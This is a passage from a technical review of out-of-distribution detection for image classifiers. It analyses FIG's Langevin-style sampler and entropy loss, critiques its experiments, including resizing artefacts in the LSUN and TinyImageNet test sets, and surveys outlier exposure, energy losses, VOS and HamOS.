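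This makes the sum of the logits roughly zero for every input, including OOD ones, provided the features are not extremely large. Entropy also depends only on the softmax probabilities, so fine-tuning with it preserves the sum. Optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, such as Adam, do not preserve the sum.

When the logits sum to zero, the inequality in step 4 holds, and equal logits must all be zero. Their energy is then zero, the highest possible value, so a downhill search moves away from giving every class the same probability. Two classes can still tie. Logits of (5, 5, −10), for example, sum to zero and give a confidence of 0.5, with an energy of −5.17. Shifting (5, 0, 0) to sum to zero gives about (3.33, −1.67, −1.67), which has a higher energy of −0.82.

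The gradient tends to break such ties. It pushes each logit $f$ in proportion to $(1+g)\exp g-1$, where $g=f/5$. This is 4.4 for a logit of 5 and 21.2 for a logit of 10, so once one class is ahead, the search mostly raises that class. It also pushes negative logits down, though less strongly, which widens the lead further.

These arguments make confident samples likely but don't guarantee them. In practice, Zhao and colleagues found that the average confidence on generated images was close to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. The energy may not be the only reason, because ordinary networks are often confident about noise before any search.

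### The sampler

FIG generates each image as follows:

1. Draw every pixel value uniformly between −1 and 1, the range to which the real images are scaled.
2. Compute the gradient of $\hat E$ with respect to the pixels and keep only the sign of each component.
3. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon/2$ in the direction that lowers the energy, and add Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$.
4. Clip any value outside the range back to −1 or 1.
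5. Return to step 2, unless the network's confidence equals 1 or the search has reached its limit of $T$ steps.

The update in steps 2 to 4 is

$$x_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x_{t-1}-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\hat E(x_{t-1})+z_t,\ -1,\ 1\Big),\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I).$$

The step size $\epsilon$ starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% every 100 steps. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend at most 20 to 30 steps, so $\epsilon$ normally stays at 0.1.

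At $\epsilon=0.1$, the gradient moves each pixel value by 0.05 per step, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about six times as large. The search can still make progress because the effects of the gradient steps add up across pixels and those of the noise mostly cancel, just as tiny changes add up in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. If the energy depends linearly on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, with slopes of equal size $m$, one signed step lowers it by $0.05\times3072\,m\approx154\,m$. The noise changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.32\times\sqrt{3072}\,m\approx18\,m$. The gradient's effect on the energy is therefore nearly nine times as large as the noise's, although clipping and changes in the gradient reduce this advantage on a real network.

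Unlike JEM, FIG has the noise that its step size calls for, but it replaces the gradient with its signs.

#### What the signs do to the sampling

Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that Langevin samples follow the density $\exp(-E)/Z$ as the step size approaches zero and the number of steps grows without limit. Keeping only the signs of the gradient avoids exploding gradients and speeds up the search, but the theorem assumes the actual gradient, so it no longer guarantees that the samples follow this density.

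The one-dimensional energy $E(x)=x^2/2$ defines a density with variance 1. Its signed gradient is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, which is the slope of $|x|$, so with small steps the signed update samples from a density proportional to $\exp(-|x|)$, which has variance 2. The update samples from the same density for the energy $50x^2$, because the signs are identical, even though the density that energy defines has a variance of only 0.01. The signed sampler ignores how steep the energy is, and this steepness determines how much more probable one input is than another. In many dimensions, the signed gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so there may be no energy that describes the samples.

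This also makes the exact form of the energy less important. Two energies that rank all inputs in the same order have the same gradient signs, so the sampler treats them identically. For the density $G$, the signs would be those of the entropy's gradient. FIG could therefore have used the same update to search directly for low entropy, which would have avoided the problem with undecided predictions.

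#### Clipping and stopping

Clipping keeps the images within the legal range. The density can only be normalised on a bounded space, because $\exp(-E)$ is never below 1 and its integral over an unbounded space is infinite for any network. However, clipping also puts many pixel values exactly on the boundary, which has zero probability under a density. If the starting point is uniform noise, the noise added in the first step alone pushes about one value in eight past an edge. After more steps, nearly one value in five is exactly −1 or 1, even without any gradient. Many pixels in the generated images should therefore have at least one colour at full strength or at zero, which is rare in photographs. A network could learn to recognise the outliers by this trait alone, much as the retrained ImageNet network of Nguyen and colleagues learned the style of CPPN images.

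Chains stop early based on confidence, not energy. This partly offsets the mismatch between the two, because a chain that reaches a confident image stops before more noise can spoil it. The condition is a softmax output of exactly 1, which is possible only through rounding. In the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, a ten-class softmax rounds to 1 when the top logit leads the others by about 19. Chains that never meet the condition run until step $T$.

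The sampler stops after a few dozen steps, too few to reach the convergence that the theorem describes. The planned decrease in step size would not provide it in a longer run either, because the step sizes sum to at most 100 however many steps it takes, and the standard conditions for convergence require a sum that grows without limit. Zhao and colleagues accept that running to convergence is impossible, but they consider it unnecessary because they need only confident images. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the images come from a noisy search, so their frequencies are poor evidence of how common each kind of false certainty is.

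Without the noise, FIG's sampling update is a PGD step constrained only to the valid image range. FIG's training loop also alternates between searching for confident inputs and penalising them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe their sampler as significantly different from PGD, because Langevin sampling finds a local optimum while PGD is used for a min-max problem. The closest comparison is ACET, whose search can change a pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas 20 of FIG's signed steps can change it by up to 0.5, and the noise can change it further.

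### The fine-tuning objective

The training loss has two terms, written here as a quantity to minimise:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\big[H(\tilde x)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on real examples $(x,y)$. The second term encourages high-entropy predictions on generated images $\tilde x$ and is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Unlike an energy penalty, it acts directly on confidence.

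The gradient of entropy almost disappears when the network is nearly certain, which makes entropy a weak training signal there. The table compares three penalties for a ten-class network, with the probability outside the top class spread evenly over the other nine. Each entry is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the top logit, so a larger number means a stronger push to lower that logit.

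| Confidence | Entropy (FIG) | Log-confidence (ACET) | Cross-entropy with uniform target (RATIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.89 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000016 | 0.000001 | 0.90 |

FIG searches for images on which its loss has the least effect, and a chain that stops early because the network's confidence has rounded to 1 contributes practically nothing to the update. Most of the update comes from images on which the network is confident but not completely certain. A uniform target, as in RATIO or the joint loss of Lee and colleagues, would have the strongest effect where the network is most certain. FIG still worked despite this weakness, since Zhao and colleagues saw confidence on newly generated images fall steadily during fine-tuning.

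#### The share of generated images

The number of generated images is a fixed fraction of the number of real ones in each batch. Zhao and colleagues used 1% in the first version of the paper and 10% in the revised one. With their pre-training batch size of 128, that is about one image and 13 images, respectively.

The loss averages each term separately, so the entropy term has the same weight whatever the share of generated images. At a share of 10%, each generated image counts about ten times as much as a real one. Raising the share makes the estimate of the entropy term less noisy but requires more sampling. Changing the entropy term's weight would require a separate coefficient, which FIG's loss doesn't have.

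Keeping the share small limits the extra computation. One search step takes about as much computation as training on the same image. With a share of 10% and 20 steps, generating the outliers takes about as much computation as training on two extra batches. ACET runs 40 steps on half of every batch, which takes about as much as training on 20 extra batches.

#### Resampling after every update

The fine-tuning algorithm combines these parts:

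1. Draw a batch of real, labelled images.
2. Run the sampler on the current network to generate new images.
3. Compute the loss on both sets.
4. Update the weights with a learning rate of 0.001, the rate at which ordinary training ended, and go back to step 1.

Unlike JEM, FIG keeps no buffer of old samples. Every image starts again from noise, which is affordable because the chains are short.

The weights affect the second term of the loss through the network's entropy on a given image and through which images the sampler produces. The update treats the images as fixed, so it accounts only for the first effect. Drawing new samples from the updated network compensates for this by showing where it is now confident. Zhao and colleagues tested a version in which the images kept coming from the original network, and it detected outliers less well. They conclude that correcting false confidence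 on some images creates it on others, so the sampling has to use the current network. Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar when they retrained their MNIST networks.

### Generated images that resemble real data

If the sampler produces an image that resembles real data, the loss asks the network to be confident about a real image in one term and undecided about a similar one in the other. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why such samples should do little harm:

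- The remaining samples are still OOD and still correct the network.
- The cross-entropy term dominates and preserves the network's ability to classify.
- In the extreme case where every sample is in-distribution, the loss becomes a known regulariser, the confidence penalty, which rewards entropy on training images and can improve accuracy on new ones.

A short calculation supports the first two reasons when such samples are rare. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the generated images follows the same distribution as the real ones, and the rest lie elsewhere. A real image in a ten-class problem then contributes $-\log p-rH$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability of its correct class. If the other nine classes share the rest equally, the loss is lowest when

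$$\frac1p=r\,\log\frac{9p}{1-p}.$$

For $r=0.1$, the best value of $p$ is 0.9996, which leaves the network almost fully confident about real images. The best value falls to 0.68 for $r=0.5$ and 0.48 for $r=1$.

The third reason is therefore weaker than it sounds. Even at $r=1$, the correct class gets by far the highest probability, so accuracy need not fall. But if the network is only 48% confident about real images, an OOD detector loses much of the contrast it relies on. Regularisers usually have a small coefficient to prevent this, whereas FIG's entropy term always has a weight of 1.

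Another reason Zhao and colleagues give for keeping the share of generated images small is that a larger set will contain more in-distribution samples, which bias the gradient. But it will also contain proportionally more OOD samples. Because the loss averages over the set, one in-distribution image in ten has the same expected effect as ten in a hundred.

The revised paper has some evidence that the proportion $r$ rises during fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues ran the sampler on a fine-tuned network and plotted the features of the samples that still had a confidence above 0.9. These samples fell among the real classes, whereas those from the original network had fallen outside them. Few samples reach such confidence by that stage, and images the network is already undecided about add almost nothing to the gradient. The risk is greatest in a long run, where the few images that still affect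 the weights may be the ones that resemble real data.

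## Fine-tuning by implicit generators (FIG): what the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, FIG made a classifier's confidence a better detector of OOD images, apparently with little loss of accuracy. On small photographs, however, much of the improvement came from test sets whose images are easy to recognise as OOD because they contain resizing errors.

### Design

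Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG19, ShuffleNetV2 and DenseNet121 networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and then fine-tuned them with FIG. They also trained ResNet18 on MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR images.

The OOD test images included scenes from LSUN and iSUN and photographs of objects from TinyImageNet, Caltech256 and COCO. These images were shrunk or cropped to match the size of the training images. The first version of the paper also reported tests on synthetic noise.

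They compared FIG with four other sources of training images:

- **Noise.** They kept FIG's fine-tuning procedure but replaced the generated samples with Gaussian or uniform noise.
- **Mixup.** This method trains on blends of two random training images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- **Adversarial samples.** They retrained the network with half of the loss on real images and half on images altered by a single gradient step, the method of Goodfellow and colleagues.
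- **GAN samples.** They retrained the network with the joint loss of Lee and colleagues.

The comparison with noise is the most informative because it changes only the source of the outliers. The comparison between CEDA and ACET isolated the effect of ACET's search in much the same way. The comparison with adversarial samples is less informative about adversarial training in general, since a single gradient step finds much weaker perturbations than PGD does.

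### Average detection

In the revised paper, a ResNet18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 had a mean AUROC of 91.2%. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise raised it to 91.7%, and FIG raised it to 95.0%. Using adversarial samples instead lowered it to 90.5%.

On SVHN, Gaussian noise already reached 98.0%, which left little room for improvement, and FIG reached 98.5%. On MiniImageNet, FIG reached 84.4%, compared with 78.9% for noise and 74.0% for adversarial samples.

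FIG did not get the best result in every experiment. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and downsized Caltech256 photographs as the outliers, its AUROC was 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for the GAN method. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, mixup had a slightly higher mean than FIG (92.5% against 92.2%), although the table shows FIG's result in bold as the best.

Zhao and colleagues report no error bars. A difference of half a point on SVHN could easily come from a different random seed, but a gain of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain that way, especially because FIG also improved the average for the other architectures.

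The first version also tested whether FIG helps detectors that do not use the unmodified confidence. One was ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input before computing the confidence. Others use features from the network's hidden layers. FIG improved the mean AUROC in all 72 combinations of six detectors, four architectures and three training sets, by 0.7 to 24.2 percentage points. FIG's loss acts only on the class probabilities, so the improvement in feature-based detectors suggests that fine-tuning also changed how the network represents unfamiliar images.

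### Where the gains come from

The first version reports AUROC separately for each test set, which shows where FIG's samples helped more than noise did. The table gives FIG's AUROC minus the AUROC from fine-tuning on Gaussian noise, in percentage points, averaged here over the four architectures.

| Test outliers | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN, shrunk | +8.7 | +15.6 |
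| LSUN, shrunk | +9.1 | +14.1 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | +9.6 | +14.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Caltech256, cropped | +2.7 | +3.0 |
| COCO, cropped | +3.6 | +5.0 |
| SVHN | −1.9 | +2.1 |

FIG's large gains are all on the three sets of shrunken images. Two of these, LSUN and TinyImageNet, also appear in cropped form, where FIG's advantage nearly disappears. For VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100, even uniform noise gave a better AUROC than FIG on all five sets that were not shrunk.

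The averages also obscure some cases where FIG did much worse than other methods. When the outliers were SVHN house numbers and the training set was CIFAR-10, VGG19 reached only 76.8% with FIG, against 84.8% with Gaussian noise and 91.9% with mixup. DenseNet121 reached 81.2% with FIG and 94.7% with the GAN method. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say FIG inevitably gives up some performance on particular outliers to improve the overall result.

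#### Resizing errors in the test sets

Liang, Li and Srikant made the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets in their work on ODIN by downsampling the original photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. They released the files, and many later researchers reused them. Tack and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the released images contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation, a common way to shrink an image, keeps one pixel from each patch and discards the rest. To reduce a picture from 256 pixels across to 32, it keeps every eighth pixel. Neighbouring pixels in the result were eight pixels apart in the original, so smooth surfaces and edges turn jagged. Better methods average over the patch. According to *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022), nearest-neighbour resizing is a main source of such artefacts, which often make detection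 results too optimistic.

Tack and colleagues measured how easy the artefacts make the task. For each image, they added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation. Their score is the distance between this total and its average over the training images:

$$s(x)=\Big|\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big|,\qquad \mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\big(x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\big)^2.$$

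The score uses no neural network and takes no account of what an image shows. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, it gave these results:

| Test outliers | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, released version | 95.7% |
| LSUN, corrected version | 44.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, released version | 90.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, corrected version | 52.8% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

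On the released LSUN images, this simple score beat a ResNet18 fine-tuned on Gaussian noise, which had an AUROC of 92.8% in the first version of the FIG paper. FIG reached 97.6%. Tack and colleagues then built a version of the images with a correct resizing operation, and the score was no better than guessing on it. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also reports unintended artefacts in the released images.

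The cropped LSUN and TinyImageNet sets have a different flaw. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), every released image has a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake. The frame makes detection easier and may have raised some methods' scores more than others.

Zhao and colleagues followed ODIN's procedure, but they don't say in the first version whether they used the released files or resized the images themselves. Their results look like what one would expect from the released files. In the revised paper, ResNet18's advantage over Gaussian noise was 6.2 points on shrunken LSUN and 7.1 points on shrunken TinyImageNet. It was only 1.1 to 2.6 points on Caltech256 and COCO, although some of these images were shrunk too, so shrinking alone doesn't seem to produce the large gains.

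FIG may help with these artefacts because its samples start from noise and stay rough. Training a network to have low confidence on them could also lower its confidence on other images with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Plain Gaussian noise is rough too, but a network quickly learns to recognise it and then learns nothing more from it, whereas FIG keeps searching for rough images that the network still classifies confidently. This explanation would also fit the losses on SVHN, since most pictures of house numbers are smooth. But ResNet18 and ShuffleNetV2 improved on SVHN, so roughness can't be the whole explanation. Testing FIG on the corrected sets would show how much of its advantage depends on the artefacts.

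#### Larger images

The MiniImageNet results are better evidence for FIG because they don't involve the shrunken LSUN or TinyImageNet files. In the first version, FIG's AUROC was 90.5% on cropped Caltech256 images and 90.6% on cropped COCO images. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise gave 80.9% and 81.0%, almost the same as no fine-tuning. On enlarged SVHN images, FIG reached 88.5% and Gaussian noise 71.0%. These are large differences on ordinary photographs and digits, but they come from a single architecture.

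The same network was weak at detecting Gaussian noise. Its AUROC was 70.4% with ordinary training, 84.1% with FIG, and 100% with training on the noise itself. The FIG result is surprising because FIG's chains start from uniform noise. At this resolution, training the network to make uncertain predictions on the chains' end points evidently did not make its predictions equally uncertain on other kinds of noise.

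### Effect on accuracy

A method that makes a classifier less confident could also make it less accurate. The first version of the paper describes FIG's accuracy as comparable to that of the original networks and second only to mixup's, and shows the accuracies only in a bar chart. The revised version has a table giving the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC, but the values appear to be half of what they should be.

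The harmonic mean of an AUROC $a$ and an accuracy $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which always lies between $a$ and $b$. The entry for ordinary training is 46.6. If this were a true harmonic mean with an AUROC of 91.2%, the accuracy would have to be 31%, which is implausible for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The likely explanation is that the calculation left out the factor of 2, so that each entry is $M=ab/(a+b)$. Solving for the accuracy gives

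$$b=\frac{Ma}{a-M}.$$

For ordinary training, this is $46.6\times91.2/(91.2-46.6)=95.3$. The last column of the table below is an inference that assumes the factor is missing and the entries refer to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | AUROC, $a$ | Table entry, $M$ | Implied accuracy, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 46.6 | 95.3% |
| FIG | 95.0% | 47.5 | 95.0% |
| Adversarial samples | 90.5% | 44.9 | 89.1% |

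An accuracy of about 95% is normal for this network and dataset, which supports the assumption. The entries have only one decimal place, so each implied accuracy could be off by about 0.2 points. The difference between 95.3% and 95.0% may therefore be entirely due to rounding, but the loss of about 6 points from adversarial samples is far larger than the rounding error.

### A vulnerability that depends on the network

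To test their conjecture that each classifier is falsely confident in its own way, Zhao, Cao and Lin separated two roles in FIG. The "teacher" is the network whose energy the sampler follows, and the "student" is the network they fine-tune on the resulting images. In normal FIG, one network plays both roles and changes after every update.

They tried three variations on CIFAR-10:

1. **A frozen teacher.** The samples kept coming from a copy of the student as it was before fine-tuning. Detection improved less than with a teacher that kept changing.
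2. **A frozen teacher with another architecture.** For example, VGG19 generated the samples for ResNet18. This generally did worse than a frozen teacher with the student's own architecture.
3. **No pre-training.** The network started from random weights and learned to classify while also learning from its own samples. This did worse than fine-tuning a trained network.

Zhao and colleagues take the first result as evidence that fine-tuning creates new false confidence. Alternatively, the original network may already have been confident in many regions, and the frozen teacher's search may have kept leading to the same few. Once the student's confidence there was low, those samples would have had no further effect. One could distinguish these explanations by measuring the original network's confidence on samples drawn from the updated network.

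The second result supports the conjecture that the vulnerability is specific to the network, but it doesn't show whether this is due to the architecture or the starting weights, because the frozen teacher with the student's architecture also had the student's starting weights. Testing a teacher with the same architecture but different random starting weights would show which matters more. Nguyen and colleagues' results with two copies of AlexNet suggest that weights alone make a considerable difference.

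The third comparison is less controlled, because the network trained from scratch also followed a different schedule. It trained for 200 epochs with a much higher initial learning rate, and the teacher changed only once per epoch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network has to be capable before its samples can show real weaknesses. This is plausible, since the regions where an untrained network is confident will mostly disappear or move as it learns, but the infrequent changes of teacher may also have contributed to the result.

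All three tests used only one set of outliers, the shrunken TinyImageNet images. If these came from ODIN's files, the tests may only show which samples best train a network to detect resizing errors.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often each network assigned each class to its generated samples. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 most often classified its samples as trucks, and VGG19 most often classified its samples as planes. The search for these samples ran for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than in training, so the proportions may differ for the images that the networks trained on.

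### Length of the search and number of samples

For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues varied the maximum length of the search from 1 to 35 steps. Detection improved as the search grew longer, then levelled off. They recommend 20 to 30 steps, arguing that the samples already have nearly 100% confidence by that point, so more steps would only take longer.

They also varied the number of generated images from 1% to 100% of the number of real ones. Small shares worked best, and they recommend 1% to 10%. They note that images generated in the same step carry similar information, which would explain why larger shares don't help, but not why they do harm. Batch normalisation may cause the harm, because if the real and generated images pass through the network together, a larger share of generated images also changes the outputs for the real ones.

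They measured these effects on the same outlier sets they used to evaluate FIG, so the recommended settings may work slightly better on those sets than on new ones.

FIG needs few samples. The revised paper's plots show networks after 1,000 updates, by which time Zhao and colleagues considered the vulnerability fixed. With batches of 128 real images, 1,000 updates amount to fewer than three passes through CIFAR-10. At a 1% share of generated images, the network would have trained on about 1,000 of them, and at 10% on about 13,000. The revised paper gives sampling speeds of 556 and 222 images per second. At the slower speed, generating 13,000 images takes about a minute.

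### What happens to the confident regions

As ResNet18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, its mean confidence on newly generated images fell from nearly 1 towards 0.1, the minimum for ten classes, while its confidence on real training images stayed high. The sampler searched the current network each time, so memorisation of earlier samples can't fully explain the fall.

But it does not show that the confident regions are gone. A short search can also fail because the network has become flat around the starting points, so the gradient no longer leads to those regions. Hein and colleagues tested ACET with a longer search than the one used in training. Zhao and colleagues ran a much longer search, of 10,000 steps, on fine-tuned networks, but they used it to produce pictures, not to measure how often it succeeds.

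The search still found low-entropy images for both fine-tuned networks, so confident regions remain. For SVHN, the images from the original network were irregular, while those from the fine-tuned one had dark lines that formed a blurry 6, the class the network assigned. This is what should happen if the network has learned to be confident only on digit-like images. For CIFAR-10, the main difference was that the fine-tuned network's "dog" images had more dark areas. Zhao and colleagues interpret the images from both fine-tuned networks as altered versions of in-distribution images. That is reasonable for the blurry 6, but darker areas do not make an image resemble a dog, so the CIFAR-10 network probably still has wrongly confident regions that a longer search can find.

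### Attacks and missing comparisons

Zhao and colleagues do not report accuracy under a PGD attack, so their results do not show whether FIG protects a classifier against small perturbations of real images. It might give some protection, as ACET did, but FIG's search, unlike ACET's, does not stay close to its starting points.

The experiments also don't include outliers altered to raise the network's confidence. Testing on such outliers can completely change the conclusion, as it did for outlier exposure in Augustin and colleagues' experiments. FIG's 95.0% on unaltered images is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker. The comparisons also omit ACET, the closest earlier method.

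No independent replication of FIG seems to have appeared. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (2022), by the same three researchers, proposed another way to make outliers. It averages ten random training images, which requires no search, and fine-tunes the network to reject those images' labels for the blend. The paper compared this method with seven others that train on outliers, but not with FIG.

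That paper shows how strongly the choice of test sets affects the results. It tests on eight collections of photographs, which don't include LSUN or TinyImageNet. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean AUROC of 78.7% on them, compared with 91.2% on the sets in the revised FIG paper. The blended images raised the mean on the eight collections from 78.7% to 82.4%. Mixup (76.5%), the GAN method (78.1%) and JEM (74.3%) all did worse than ordinary training.

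However, not all of the lower scores reflect false certainty. Three of the eight collections contain only birds, only dogs, or only cats and dogs, and all three animals are CIFAR-10 classes. When the network confidently labels one of these photographs "dog", it may be right, but its confidence still lowers the AUROC.

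## Sampling outliers in feature space: VOS and HamOS, 2022-2025

FIG has to generate its outliers, but photographs of unfamiliar things are easy to collect. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trained classifiers on such photographs, and it is the natural comparison for methods that generate their own outliers. Later researchers who wanted to avoid collecting photographs often sampled outliers from the network's internal features instead of from pixels. VOS and HamOS both do this, but neither searches for points where the classifier is wrongly confident.

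### Training on real outliers

Outlier exposure fine-tunes a trained classifier on the loss

$$\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\Big],$$

where $x'$ is an outlier photograph and $\lambda=0.5$ for images. The second term is the confidence penalty that RATIO later combined with a search around each outlier.

For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, with the CIFAR images removed. Training on these outliers raised mean AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. Using ordinary photographs as outliers raised a house-number classifier's AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

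Synthetic outliers did much worse than real ones in the same paper. A classifier trained with noised images as outliers quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. The GAN method of Lee and colleagues raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning that network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Variety mattered more than quantity, since outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes worked much better than outliers from 10, while 50,000 varied photographs worked almost as well as the full collection.

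Liu and colleagues kept the real outliers but replaced the penalty on confidence with one on energy:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big].$$

They added this to the cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.1. Suppose $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$. A training image with an energy of −20 then adds 9 to the loss, and an outlier with an energy of −7 adds 4. Once the training image is below −23 and the outlier above −5, neither adds anything. This gives the energy a limit that JEM's loss lacks, so the network gains nothing by raising the energy of outliers indefinitely. (The paper's lists of candidate values put $m_{\text{in}}$ above $m_{\text{out}}$, but the loss opens a gap only if $m_{\text{in}}$ is lower, so the two lists are probably swapped.)

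On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 51.0% using an ordinary network's confidence, 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after training with the energy loss. On CIFAR-100, it was 80.4%, 58.1% and 47.6%. Classification error changed little, from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. The energy-loss figures come from a detector that scores inputs by their energy. Training with an energy penalty does not necessarily lower the softmax confidence on outliers.

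### Why sample features

The usual argument for generating outliers is that specialised fields may have no large collection of suitable real images, and that someone has to check real outliers for examples of the training classes. There are three reasons to generate them in feature space.

The first is that feature space has fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to estimate where the training data lie. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image to 512 features before its last layer computes the logits.

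Sampling features also takes less compute per sample. Each search step on pixels, as in FIG, requires a gradient through the whole network, whereas a feature vector can go directly into the last layer.

Outliers are also easier to place close to the classes in feature space. Training gathers the features of each class into a cluster, so a method can choose a point at the edge of one cluster or between two. Pixel space has no equally simple method, because the point halfway between two photographs is just the two images overlaid.

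### VOS: unlikely draws from each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. At each training step it does the following:

1. Store the latest feature vectors of each class, 1,000 per class in their main experiments. Compute a mean $\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes.
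2. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian $\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma)$ and keep the one with the lowest density. This is the virtual outlier $v$.
3. Multiply $v$ by the weights of the last layer to get logits, and compute the energy $E(v)$ from them.
4. Update the network on its ordinary loss plus a term that separates the energies of virtual outliers from those of real data.

The added term is a logistic loss:

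$$L=\mathbb E_{v}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}\big)\big]+\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log\big(1+e^{\phi(E(x))}\big)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is a small network that maps the energy to a score, which should be positive for outliers and negative for real data. Using $\phi$ removes the need to choose two margins by hand. Because $\phi$ can learn almost any curve, the loss requires the two sets of energies to differ but does not strictly require outliers to have the higher energy. The detector uses $\phi(E(x))$ at test time, so it still works if outliers have the lower energy.

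In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre. With 512 features, even the least likely of 10,000 draws is typically only about 12% further from the centre than an average draw, measured in units of the Gaussian's spread. Outliers chosen this way therefore stay close to the class, as intended, but some may lie among the real features if the Gaussian fits those features poorly.

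#### How VOS compares with other outliers

Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. They trained one on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and tested it on photographs from COCO that contain none of those classes. The table compares sources of training outliers. All rows except the first and last use the same network and training setup as VOS.

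| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy score only | 83.7% |
| Blends of training objects | 61.2–64.0% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Training features with added noise | 66.7–68.0% |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

VOS did almost as well as using real photographs as outliers, but pure noise in feature space gave nearly half of VOS's improvement over training without outliers. The result for VOS varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so its lead over noise is probably real but not large. Putting the virtual outliers in an extra class lowered AUROC to 85.3%. Lee and colleagues also got poor results with an extra class.

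For a CIFAR-10 classifier, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% with the energy score alone to 24.9%, while accuracy went from 94.8% to 94.7%. Liu and colleagues had reached 3.3% on the same six outlier datasets by training on real photographs. Two of the six, the shrunken LSUN images and iSUN, may be easier to detect because of resizing errors.

### HamOS: chains between the classes

In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) argue that Gaussian sampling produces outliers with too little variety, and that some VOS outliers fall inside the class clusters. Their method, HamOS, generates outliers with a Markov chain, in which each point depends on the one before.

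HamOS adds a second output to a trained classifier. Alongside the usual last layer, a small network called a projection head converts the features to a vector of length 1, so every input becomes a point on a sphere. The sphere has 128 dimensions for CIFAR and 256 for ImageNet. All the sampling takes place on it:

1. For each class, find the four nearest classes and start a chain midway between it and each of them.
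2. Measure how far a point $z$ is from both classes, $u$ and $v$. For each class, take the distance from $z$ to its 200th nearest stored training vector, written $d_u(z)$ and $d_v(z)$. The energy is $U(z)=-\log\frac{d_u(z)+d_v(z)}{2}$, so it is low far from both classes.
3. Give the point a random momentum $q$ and move it along the sphere in three short steps, using the energy gradient to adjust the momentum on the way.
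4. Accept or reject the new point. If it is rejected, the chain stays where it was.
5. Return to step 3 until the chain has run for five rounds, and collect its positions as outliers.

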